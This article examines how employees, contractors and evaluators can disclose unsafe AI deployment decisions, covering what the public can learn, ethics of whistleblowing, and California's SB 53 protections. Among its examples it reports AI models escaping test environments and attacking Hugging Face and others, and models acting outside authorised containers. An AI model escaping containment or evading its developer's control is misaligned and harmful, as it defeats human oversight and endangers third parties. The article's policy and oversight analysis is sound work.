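# Outside disclosure of unsafe AI deployment decisions by employees and third parties

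## What outsiders can and cannot know about a deployment decision

Outside disclosure means telling a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public something that a company has not disclosed. In artificial intelligence (AI), it often concerns a deployment decision, which is a developer's choice to put a model into use for the public, for selected customers or inside the company. When an employee takes the same worry to a manager or the board, that is internal reporting.

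The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, publish a good deal about their models' risks. A 2025 California law requires them to publish some of this information, but they choose most of what they disclose. A reader who has only the published documents can seldom tell which tests a company ran, what its staff disagreed about, or whether someone skipped a precaution.

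### From training to release

A release involves roughly seven steps: training, internal use, evaluation, review, decision, system card and the release itself. Companies overlap these steps and sometimes reorder them.

During training, hardly anyone except the staff who run the work knows what went into the model or how capable it seems. Developers do not normally announce a training run, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require them to. The act's main requirement to publish information about a new model applies when the developer deploys it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

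Staff then begin to use the model, often while testing continues. Apollo Research (2025), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that in early 2026 these unannounced models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers seldom publish anything at this stage, but OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of one model had exposed kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and that it had paused access. In its scorecard of developers, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use begins, which suggests that the assessment has sometimes come afterwards.

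Developers' own staff run most evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, and outside evaluators run some. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the European Union's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test each new frontier model, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier model, or safer. The evaluation team has the full results, while the public normally gets a summary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues that the public also needs to know how much time and access outside evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to disclose. Without those details, readers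 may assume that a model is safe merely because it was tested.

Next, staff compare the results with the company's safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53), its published rules for which test results require which safeguards. The rules are public, but how the company applies them to a particular model is mostly private. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists the kinds of evidence the company weighs, from model tests to expert advice and the monitoring of earlier releases, but outsiders have to guess how it weighs them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps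 such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect how young the field is, and they scored written commitments rather than conduct. Still, when a commitment is unclear, outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept it.

The decision itself is the least visible part of a deployment. Executives make it, overseen in some companies by a board committee, and outsiders usually learn only that a model was released. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, points to a rare disclosure that emerged only because of a lawsuit. Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified during the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's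 power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders could not tell from an ordinary release whether leadership had used that power.

When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers, among other things, tests related to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. In the first, in February 2026, it said that it expected to publish one every three to six months and that the reports would cover more than the properties of individual models.

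Once a model is released, customers and independent researchers can test its behaviour. They still cannot tell from those tests why it was released or what results the company had at the time.

### Who makes outside disclosures

Current employees see the most, but rarely everything. A member of the evaluation team may know of a bad result but not how executives interpreted it. Former employees know only what was true when they left, and that knowledge quickly becomes outdated because models change every few months.

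Contractors see little of a company's reasoning, but they handle its models directly and may notice a missing safeguard before anyone in management does. The group can be large. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to the platforms on which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models.

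Commissioned evaluators need a company's invitation and work under conditions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They could, however, redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central. Readers therefore can't assume that a commissioned report includes everything the evaluator saw.

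Uninvited researchers usually test models through the same access as any customer. Journalists mostly depend on the other groups for facts, which they check, put in context and bring to an audience.

### Four kinds of hidden fact

A developer's staff know important things about a model's risks that regulators, customers and the public cannot find out, which economists and lawyers call information asymmetry. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting better statutes, argue that employees are much better placed to detect risks than any regulator. They cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. These figures are suggestive at best for AI, because fraud breaks a known law and leaves financial records, while a dangerous deployment may do neither.

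Tests that a developer never publishes are the hardest to notice. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own framework and the results. A test that staff ran outside the framework need not appear, and readers of the system card cannot tell that it is missing. Redactions, by contrast, are visible, and under the text at AGORA, a developer that redacts part of a required document must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the original for five years. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contained one incident that the company had redacted in full. Anthropic had asked an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, to check a draft against internal records, and the resulting review rated that incident, whose details readers cannot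 see, among the most informative about the models' alignment, meaning whether they act as their developer intends.

Even outsiders with official standing may not get the information they want. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had withheld the logs of several security incidents and disclosed very little about the results of its follow-up experiments.

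A developer can also report results selectively, which can make a report too reassuring even if every sentence in it is true. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models automating research to be very low. METR (2026), which had seen additional non-public material, concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support that judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised. Ordinary readers therefore could not check this evidence.

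SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. But only someone who has seen the full results can know that a summary of them is misleading.

Developers have a serious argument for withholding details. After METR published a study in November 2026 of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the material was commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk under study. He may well be right, but the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement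 quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A company can also skip a safeguard or review, on purpose or by mistake, without outsiders knowing. The clearest recent case involves the 133 million exchanges in The Next Web's headline. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms. A software flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's February risk report, published during this period, did not treat the platforms as a source of risk.

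Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported, and said that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely. No publication rule would have exposed the gap earlier. SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access that a developer gives to third parties mainly for developing or evaluating a model, which arguably describes these contractors' work.

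A company may also use a model internally without telling anyone. The public learned of "Model 2" because Anthropic chose to include it in the August report. The model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it and had not put it through the full set of pre-deployment tests. Casar had asked how often in the past year an internally deployed Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told anyone. He wrote that the reply did not address the question.

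### What the publication rules leave out

Internal use is the clearest case in which the rules give governments information that other outsiders do not get. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party receives it, so a model used only inside the company triggers no public transparency report. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, according to AGORA's copy. Similarly, in Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice report serious incidents to the European AI Office, as Kodama and Chen note. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes this as a wider trend, in which voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly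 move disclosure out of public view.

A public account of a weakness can help an attacker, which is a reason to use confidential channels. Bommasani and colleagues accept such channels for sensitive commercial information, but in many cases they prefer public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms.

SB 53 also limits its duties to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). A model below that threshold may not need a transparency report under the act, however capable it is. (The count includes the training of any earlier model that the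 developer modified, so Kaplan's disclosure does not establish whether a particular release falls below the threshold.) Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but it could stop publishing any that the law does not require.

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues warned that a company might break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. SB 53 has since made large developers' safety frameworks binding, with penalties of up to one million dollars per violation. But Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A breach is also harder to prove when the framework is vague.

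### The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made the first collective statement of this problem on 4 June 2024, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

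The signatories wrote that companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, but had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking, and OpenAI's exit agreements became the best-known example. Ordinary whistleblower law gave little help because it focused on illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

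"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to commit to dropping agreements that forbid criticism over risks, setting up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, supporting a culture of open criticism, and not retaliating against staff who publish confidential risk information after other processes have failed. The letter conceded that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but said they should stay free to go to the public until then. SB 53 and the European rules have since created duties that did not exist at the time, but the letter's description of who holds the information is less dated.

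### The questions a discloser must answer

Someone who learns one of these hidden facts must first ask whether the concern is strong enough to disclose. Insiders see only part of what happens, so they may not know that another team has already fixed the problem behind an alarming test result. The law often applies a standard of reasonable belief, which protects disclosers who turn out to be wrong if a reasonable person with the same facts could have believed the same thing.

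The law forbids retaliation against someone who makes a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on its content, who receives it and what the discloser believes. The discloser's job can matter too. SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law lists these incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and requires frontier developers to report them to the state.

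Someone disclosing an unsafe deployment decision can go to a regulator, who can demand documents, or to a journalist, who cannot demand them but can publish. The custom for a researcher who finds a flaw from outside is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed or standard period. A right to describe a danger does not automatically include a right to copy and hand over the files that prove it.

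It also matters when outsiders learn about a deployment decision. Many legal deadlines run from when a person knew the relevant facts (actual knowledge) or would have known them with reasonable diligence (constructive knowledge), whichever came first. The release date matters too, because a warning that arrives before release can still change the decision, while a month later millions of people may already be using the model.

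## Deciding whether to report internally first or go outside

An employee who learns something worrying about a deployment has to work out what kind of problem it is before deciding whom to tell. The same fact can point to a crime, a false statement, a danger that no law prohibits, or a reasonable decision by someone who knows more.

### Sorting the concern

A hypothetical developer tests a new model with software meant to record everything the model does. An engineer notices that the software recorded nothing for two weeks. Which kind of concern this is depends on other facts.

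| Kind of concern | When the missing records would be an example | Evidence it needs | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of law | The developer's safety framework promises this monitoring, and SB 53 makes the framework binding | The framework's wording on that date, and proof of the gap | The framework allowed an exception, or a newer version dropped the promise |
| False public statement | The system card reports continuous monitoring | The published sentence, and an internal record that contradicts it | The sentence refers to other tests, or its writers did not know of the gap |
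| Serious danger that breaks no law | No rule or promise covers these tests, but the model could reach outside computers | What the model can do, what it could reach, and how likely and how bad the result would be | Another safeguard, such as an isolated network, covers the same danger |
| Disagreement with a judgment call | Managers knew of the gap and accepted it for stated reasons | The reasons, and any fact the managers overlooked | The managers had information that the engineer lacks |

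A breach or a false statement is usually easier to prove than a danger, because anyone can compare the rule or the published statement with the record. With AI, the rule may be unclear. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and that their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, so it matters which version applied at the time.

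A disagreement over a judgment call normally belongs inside the company. It is more serious if the decision-makers never saw the bad result, or if the company then misrepresented the decision in public.

An engineer who opened a log and found it empty has first-hand knowledge. A colleague who only heard about it has hearsay, which is a reason to ask questions but a poor basis for an accusation. A dated message or log from the time is better evidence than memory, though even a genuine document can mislead if it is a draft or if a later test overturned it.

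How much checking is enough depends on who is doing it. Ganz and Koch would compare the discloser with someone of similar expertise, so a monitoring specialist should rule out explanations that an office administrator would never think of. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This should help with general technical questions, but probably less when the worrying fact is so specific that describing it would reveal confidential information.

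A person's motive for disclosing is a poor test of the disclosure, and someone judging it learns more from the evidence. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect disclosures regardless of motive, and Bouville (2007) points out in *Whistle-blowing and morality* that a person whose life is saved out of greed or revenge still has reason to be thankful.

### De George's conditions

Most writers on the ethics of disclosure assume that employees owe their employer some loyalty, so going outside needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* entry, however, cites Ronald Duska's view that employment is merely an exchange of labour for money and creates no such duty.

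The business ethicist Richard De George wrote the best-known set of conditions, which he offered as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. Going public about a product's safety is permissible if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the employees have told their superiors of their concern; and
3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

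It becomes a duty only if two more conditions hold:

4. the employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the employee is right and the company wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

De George therefore permits some disclosures even when the evidence is too weak to make them a duty. Kenyon's *Repercussions and responsibility* uses a summary of a later, less demanding version, in which employees need to try internal procedures only as far as is reasonable and safe, and the duty to disclose also depends on the risk to themselves. In the wording given in The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*, the harm can come from a company's policy as well as its product, and can fall on employees as well as the public, so the conditions also cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

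### Davis's complicity account

The philosopher Michael Davis thought these conditions did not fit what happens to whistleblowers. He raised three objections, which he called the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure.

The standard theory rests on the moral premise that people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice, as Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* puts it. The objection about burden is that whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal, so the theory would seldom require them to act.

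Missing harm refers to cases where there is no harm left to prevent. Davis's example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. The seven astronauts were already dead. Boisjoly's testimony helped keep the official record accurate, but a false record is a harm only in a stretched sense of the word.

The objection about failure is that whistleblowers often do not stop the harm they warn about. Few could have had strong evidence beforehand that they would succeed.

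Davis proposed that the purpose of disclosure is to avoid taking part in a wrong. In Kenyon's paraphrase, voluntary members of an organisation have a duty to disclose a problem if they know of it through their involvement, believe that the organisation is acting wrongly, and believe that their own work contributes to the problem and that the problem will probably continue unless they report it. These beliefs must be justified and true. Davis has no separate rule about trying internal channels first, but they matter indirectly, because an employee who could end the wrong by telling a manager has no need to publish anything.

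In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) replies that the three paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory or misreadings of the famous cases. Kline's main criticism is that Davis cannot explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowers even though disclosure may ruin a company's reputation and put its employees out of work. This is a good objection to Davis's theory as an explanation of the law, since a legislature has more reason to prevent deaths than to keep an engineer's conscience clean, but it is a weaker objection to the theory as advice to the engineer.

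Bouville doubts that disclosure can be a duty. He argues that anyone could save more lives than any whistleblower has by selling their house and sending the money to starving people, yet nobody does, so nobody is in a position to demand a comparable sacrifice from an employee. He has a point about the sacrifice, but an engineer who helped build a dangerous product is more responsible for it than a stranger is for a famine. Davis draws this distinction in his account.

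### A risk that has not yet caused harm

Both accounts grew out of cases in which a known defect killed people, such as the Challenger disaster and the Ford Pinto's dangerous fuel tank. Many AI concerns, however, are about harm that will probably not happen.

Suppose an evaluator has good evidence that releasing a model has a 2 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 20 deaths, although very likely nobody will die. De George's first condition requires that a product *will* do harm, so read literally, it is not met.

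De George's fifth condition, strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm, is even harder to meet. If going public has a one-in-four chance of making the company add a safeguard that halves the risk, disclosure would save 2.5 lives on average (20 × ¼ × ½), which is a lot for one person to achieve. But the chance that it would prevent an actual attack is only 0.25 percent, which is too low to meet the condition. Taken literally, his conditions would almost never require anyone to disclose the risk of an unlikely catastrophe, however large.

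Counting expected harm is the obvious repair, but it makes De George's demand for documents especially important, because anyone can multiply a guessed probability by an enormous number of deaths and feel justified. The 2 percent has to come from test results or recorded behaviour that an impartial observer could inspect, rather than from the evaluator's general view of AI. Even an observer who accepted the figure might think the model's benefits worth the risk. Developers publish so little about the risk they will accept that there is seldom an official number to compare the 2 percent with.

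Davis's account handles cases without harm better. Exposing the public to a 2 percent chance of mass death without telling them may be wrong on the day of release even if nothing ever happens, and a false system card is wrong as soon as the company publishes it. His account is harder to apply to judgment calls, because it requires the discloser's belief to be true and the staff disagree about whether the release is wrong.

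Davis's account also gives great weight to the discloser's job. An evaluator whose results the company cites to support a release contributes to it directly, while a payroll clerk who happens to see the same file hardly contributes but could warn people just as well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Davis also limits whistleblowing to current insiders. Most signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had already left OpenAI, so they would not count. De George's view makes more sense here, because a former employee's warning can prevent just as much harm.

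### The case for starting inside

An internal report can work quickly. A manager can turn a monitor back on within hours, while a regulator would first have to establish what the monitor does. Colleagues also have the expertise to say whether a result is alarming or merely odd. And it is fair to give people a chance to correct a mistake before accusing them of it in public.

Managers may not know about the problem. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) observe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the staff who carry out a safety framework know more about it than senior management and the board do. Anthropic's switched-off biological-weapons filters are a plausible example. If a contractor had noticed and told the right engineer, the problem might have ended within days.

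Security is another reason to report internally first, because each additional person who knows the details of a weakness may leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study of 247 security incidents that reached public companies through third parties between 2000 and 2020. The figure supports only the general point that sharing sensitive material has risks, because these incidents were not cases of whistleblowing.

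### The case against

Internal reporting takes time, and the release may go ahead in the meantime. De George's requirement to take a concern all the way to the board suits a car that will be on sale for years better than a model due out in three weeks. According to EBSCO, experts generally favour internal channels first but make exceptions for immediate danger and for cases where a report would let the employer remove or cover up evidence. Ganz and Koch add an exception for wrongdoing that continues unaddressed, which international standards recognise as a ground for going public.

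An internal report also exposes the person who makes it. If the story later reaches a newspaper, the company will first suspect whoever complained about it internally. Kenyon argues that writers who recommend internal reporting are picturing an employee senior and credible enough to do it safely. For others, she thinks, reporting internally may keep the concern from being heard and still get them punished. She would expect more of privileged employees than of vulnerable ones. In an AI company, the vulnerable might include contractors and the many foreign staff who, as Ganz and Koch point out, depend on their employer for visa sponsorship.

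Managers may also bury the report. The Employment Law Group, a firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that the ethical duty to report internally no longer applies when a company has no effective channel for it. The firm has an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to see why anyone should have to exhaust a process that does not work.

Ganz and Koch recommend an internal reporting channel that is anonymous and confidential and answers to the board instead of the executives or the company's lawyers. The person who reported should get monthly updates, and officers and directors should see the reports and responses every quarter. SB 53 already requires large developers to have an anonymous internal process.

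Outsiders can learn little from published documents about whether an internal channel works. Stelling and colleagues looked for related safeguards in twelve companies' safety frameworks. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company may have such people without mentioning them in its framework, but an employee who relied on these documents would often not know whom to approach. Company policies on raising concerns are separate from these frameworks, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative is campaigning for companies to publish them.

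Talking to a visiting outside reviewer can be a middle route between reporting internally and going outside. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other industries suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from upper management, but they warn that staff may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer. When they wrote, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 were the only AI developers that had committed to outside reviews of compliance with their frameworks.

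### What happens to people who speak up

The figures most often quoted come from interviews that the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe published in 1999. Bouville reports that two thirds of the whistleblowers they studied lost their jobs or had to retire, and employers in their field then blacklisted them. Two thirds had severe financial problems, 84 percent had severe depression or anxiety, and more than half had family problems. Bouville does not give the number of people interviewed.

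These numbers almost certainly overstate the danger of an ordinary internal report. Someone who tells a manager about a broken monitor, sees it fixed and goes back to work is unlikely to end up in a study of whistleblowers. C. Fred Alford, whom Bouville also quotes, even says that retaliation defines a whistleblower, and that without it the person is just a responsible employee. The figures also predate the AI industry, whose staff are scarcer and often richer than those in the study. The figures still show how badly things can go once an employer treats someone as an opponent.

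### The warnings at OpenAI

In late September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the *New York Times* (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*) that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests of their abilities and security. The employees sent the emails months before July, when the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

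Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to the full text in DT Next. The workers said the company added no security measures in response. Two employees also said staff had raised similar concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

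Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any report seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the reply as reported, he did not dispute that executives received the emails or that they gave the answer described.

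The reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt about the warning, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on unnamed employees who were not authorised to speak. Nobody has shown that closer monitoring would have prevented the July attacks, although it might well have caught them sooner. The warning also looks more persuasive in hindsight, because executives at a large company receive many worried emails and readers hear only about those whose warnings came true.

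On a strict reading of De George's criteria, the two employees may not have been justified in going outside before July. They had told their superiors, as he requires, but the report does not mention any approach to the board or to its Safety and Security Committee, so they still had a step to take. They would also have struggled to show an impartial observer how likely an escape was, because the evidence would have come from the monitoring that was missing. On Davis's account, their justification would depend on whether running poorly monitored tests was a serious wrong in itself and whether they helped to run them. Running the tests was at least arguably a serious wrong, because a failure could harm other companies that had never agreed to the risk.

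The executives' answer, which was about the release schedule, is a better guide than either set of conditions. If they had written that another team was watching the models, the employees could have checked, and might have dropped the matter. When managers answer a safety concern without disputing the facts, raising it with them again is unlikely to turn up an innocent explanation, and the case for going to the board or a regulator becomes much stronger.

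Internal warnings at OpenAI sometimes worked. In the same week as the *Times* report, the company announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. By then, though, the July attacks had made such concerns much harder to dismiss.

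## What United States law protects

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, as the legal think tank LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railways, food processing and workplace safety, but not yet for AI. States have added their own whistleblower laws.

These laws mostly provide remedies after an employer has retaliated. An employer that fires someone for a protected disclosure may have to pay compensation or reinstate them, but the employee has to bring the claim and prove it.

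### California's general law

California law matters most because most developers of the leading models have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers every employee in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows a breach of federal, state or local law. The protection covers disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the breach, or a public body holding an inquiry.

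Section 1102.5 does not cover a danger that breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon if they put a little effort into getting around its refusals. Until recently, an employee who took that result to the government would have had no protection under the section unless the release broke some other rule.

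SB 53 has narrowed this gap indirectly by making some bad practices illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists what employees in any job can now report under the older section, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, a missing or incomplete transparency report, an unreported critical safety incident, and a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that this is the first legal protection for employees who correct what a company says about its framework, though it covers only corrections made to officials or inside the company.

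The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. The employee's own lawsuit, which can lead to damages and a court order, is a more serious deterrent.

California's courts also let employees sue for wrongful discharge when a firing violates public policy. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that this gives AI employees significant rights without the hurdles in SB 53. She may be right, but judges developed these claims case by case, and LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether one will succeed. That makes them hard to rely on when an employee is deciding whether to speak.

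### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. The central one, section 1107.1 (reproduced on FindLaw), protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a disclosure shows either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. The most important addition is that the danger does not have to involve a violation of any law.

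The definition of catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets out, is demanding. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

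- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a covered employee can report a danger from a model that the company uses only internally, even though the act requires no public report about such a model. The employee also does not need to think the harm is likely. A 2 percent chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people could qualify as a foreseeable and material risk, although it falls outside a literal reading of De George's conditions. The act sets no minimum probability, so a court would have to decide.

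A covered employee can disclose the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline also accepts these reports. The act does not define "federal authority", so a member of Congress may not count as one. Luskin complains that the act does not make clear whether it means California's Attorney General or the federal one, but this hardly matters because the federal one would count as a federal authority anyway.

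It is also unclear what an official would do with the report. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. Warnings about a lawful danger are not protected if employees send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Employees can still report a breach of law to that office under section 1102.5.

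Large developers must also run an internal process that covered employees can use to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report. If the OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poorly monitored tests were covered employees and had used such a process, the directors should have seen the warning and the answer about the release schedule within about three months.

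An employee may use the internal channel on a good-faith belief, which only has to be honest, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported worry, and whom the company then identifies and punishes, has used the channel properly but has no claim under section 1107.1. The act does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which may not be difficult when only a few people ran the test in question. Reports to the Attorney General also come with no guarantee of anonymity or confidentiality.

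One strength of the remedies is that an employee can ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to use their rights. The order stays in force while the company appeals.

It is less certain what money an employee can recover. Luskin observes that the act provides for attorney's fees but does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages, while LawAI reads it as carrying the Labor Code's ordinary remedies. The remedies in section 1107.1 are in addition to those under other state laws, so an employee who reports a breach of law should also have the remedies for violations of section 1102.5, which protects the same report. Luskin's doubt is harder to dismiss when the report concerns only a danger that breaks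 no law.

Section 1107.2 requires the Attorney General to publish a summary of covered employees' reports each year, starting in 2027. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise the employees' confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or public safety.

### Where SB 53 stops

It is not yet clear exactly who counts as a covered employee. LawAI suggests that a broad reading would include anyone in information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risk. A payroll clerk who sees an alarming file is almost certainly not covered, and would be protected only for reporting a breach of law.

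Neither California statute covers contractors. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee, but few would want to depend on winning. The contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms probably could not have relied on SB 53 if they had noticed that the biological-weapons filters were off. Staff of outside evaluation organisations have the same problem.

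The single-incident rule excludes some very large harms. Suppose a model helps five unconnected groups make a nerve agent, and each attack kills or seriously injures 20 people. The total is 100, but no single incident passes the threshold. Large harms also do not count unless they involve one of the required kinds of model behaviour. LawAI notes that if a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk does not count, however much damage the attack might do. Expert help with conventional explosives does not count either.

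The act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin compares such activity to the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful and still killed people.

SB 53 gives no express protection to someone who goes to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

The last gap is that section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below the threshold. "Most" suggests that at least one was above it, in which case Anthropic's covered employees are protected, because the section covers catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's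 general-purpose models, including smaller ones.

The threshold is therefore a bigger problem for staff at a company that has never crossed it. Such a company might build a leading model with better methods and less computing power. SB 53 would then not protect its employees for reporting dangers, and would give the company no duties whose breach they could report. Employees may also be unable to find out whether the law covers them, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used.

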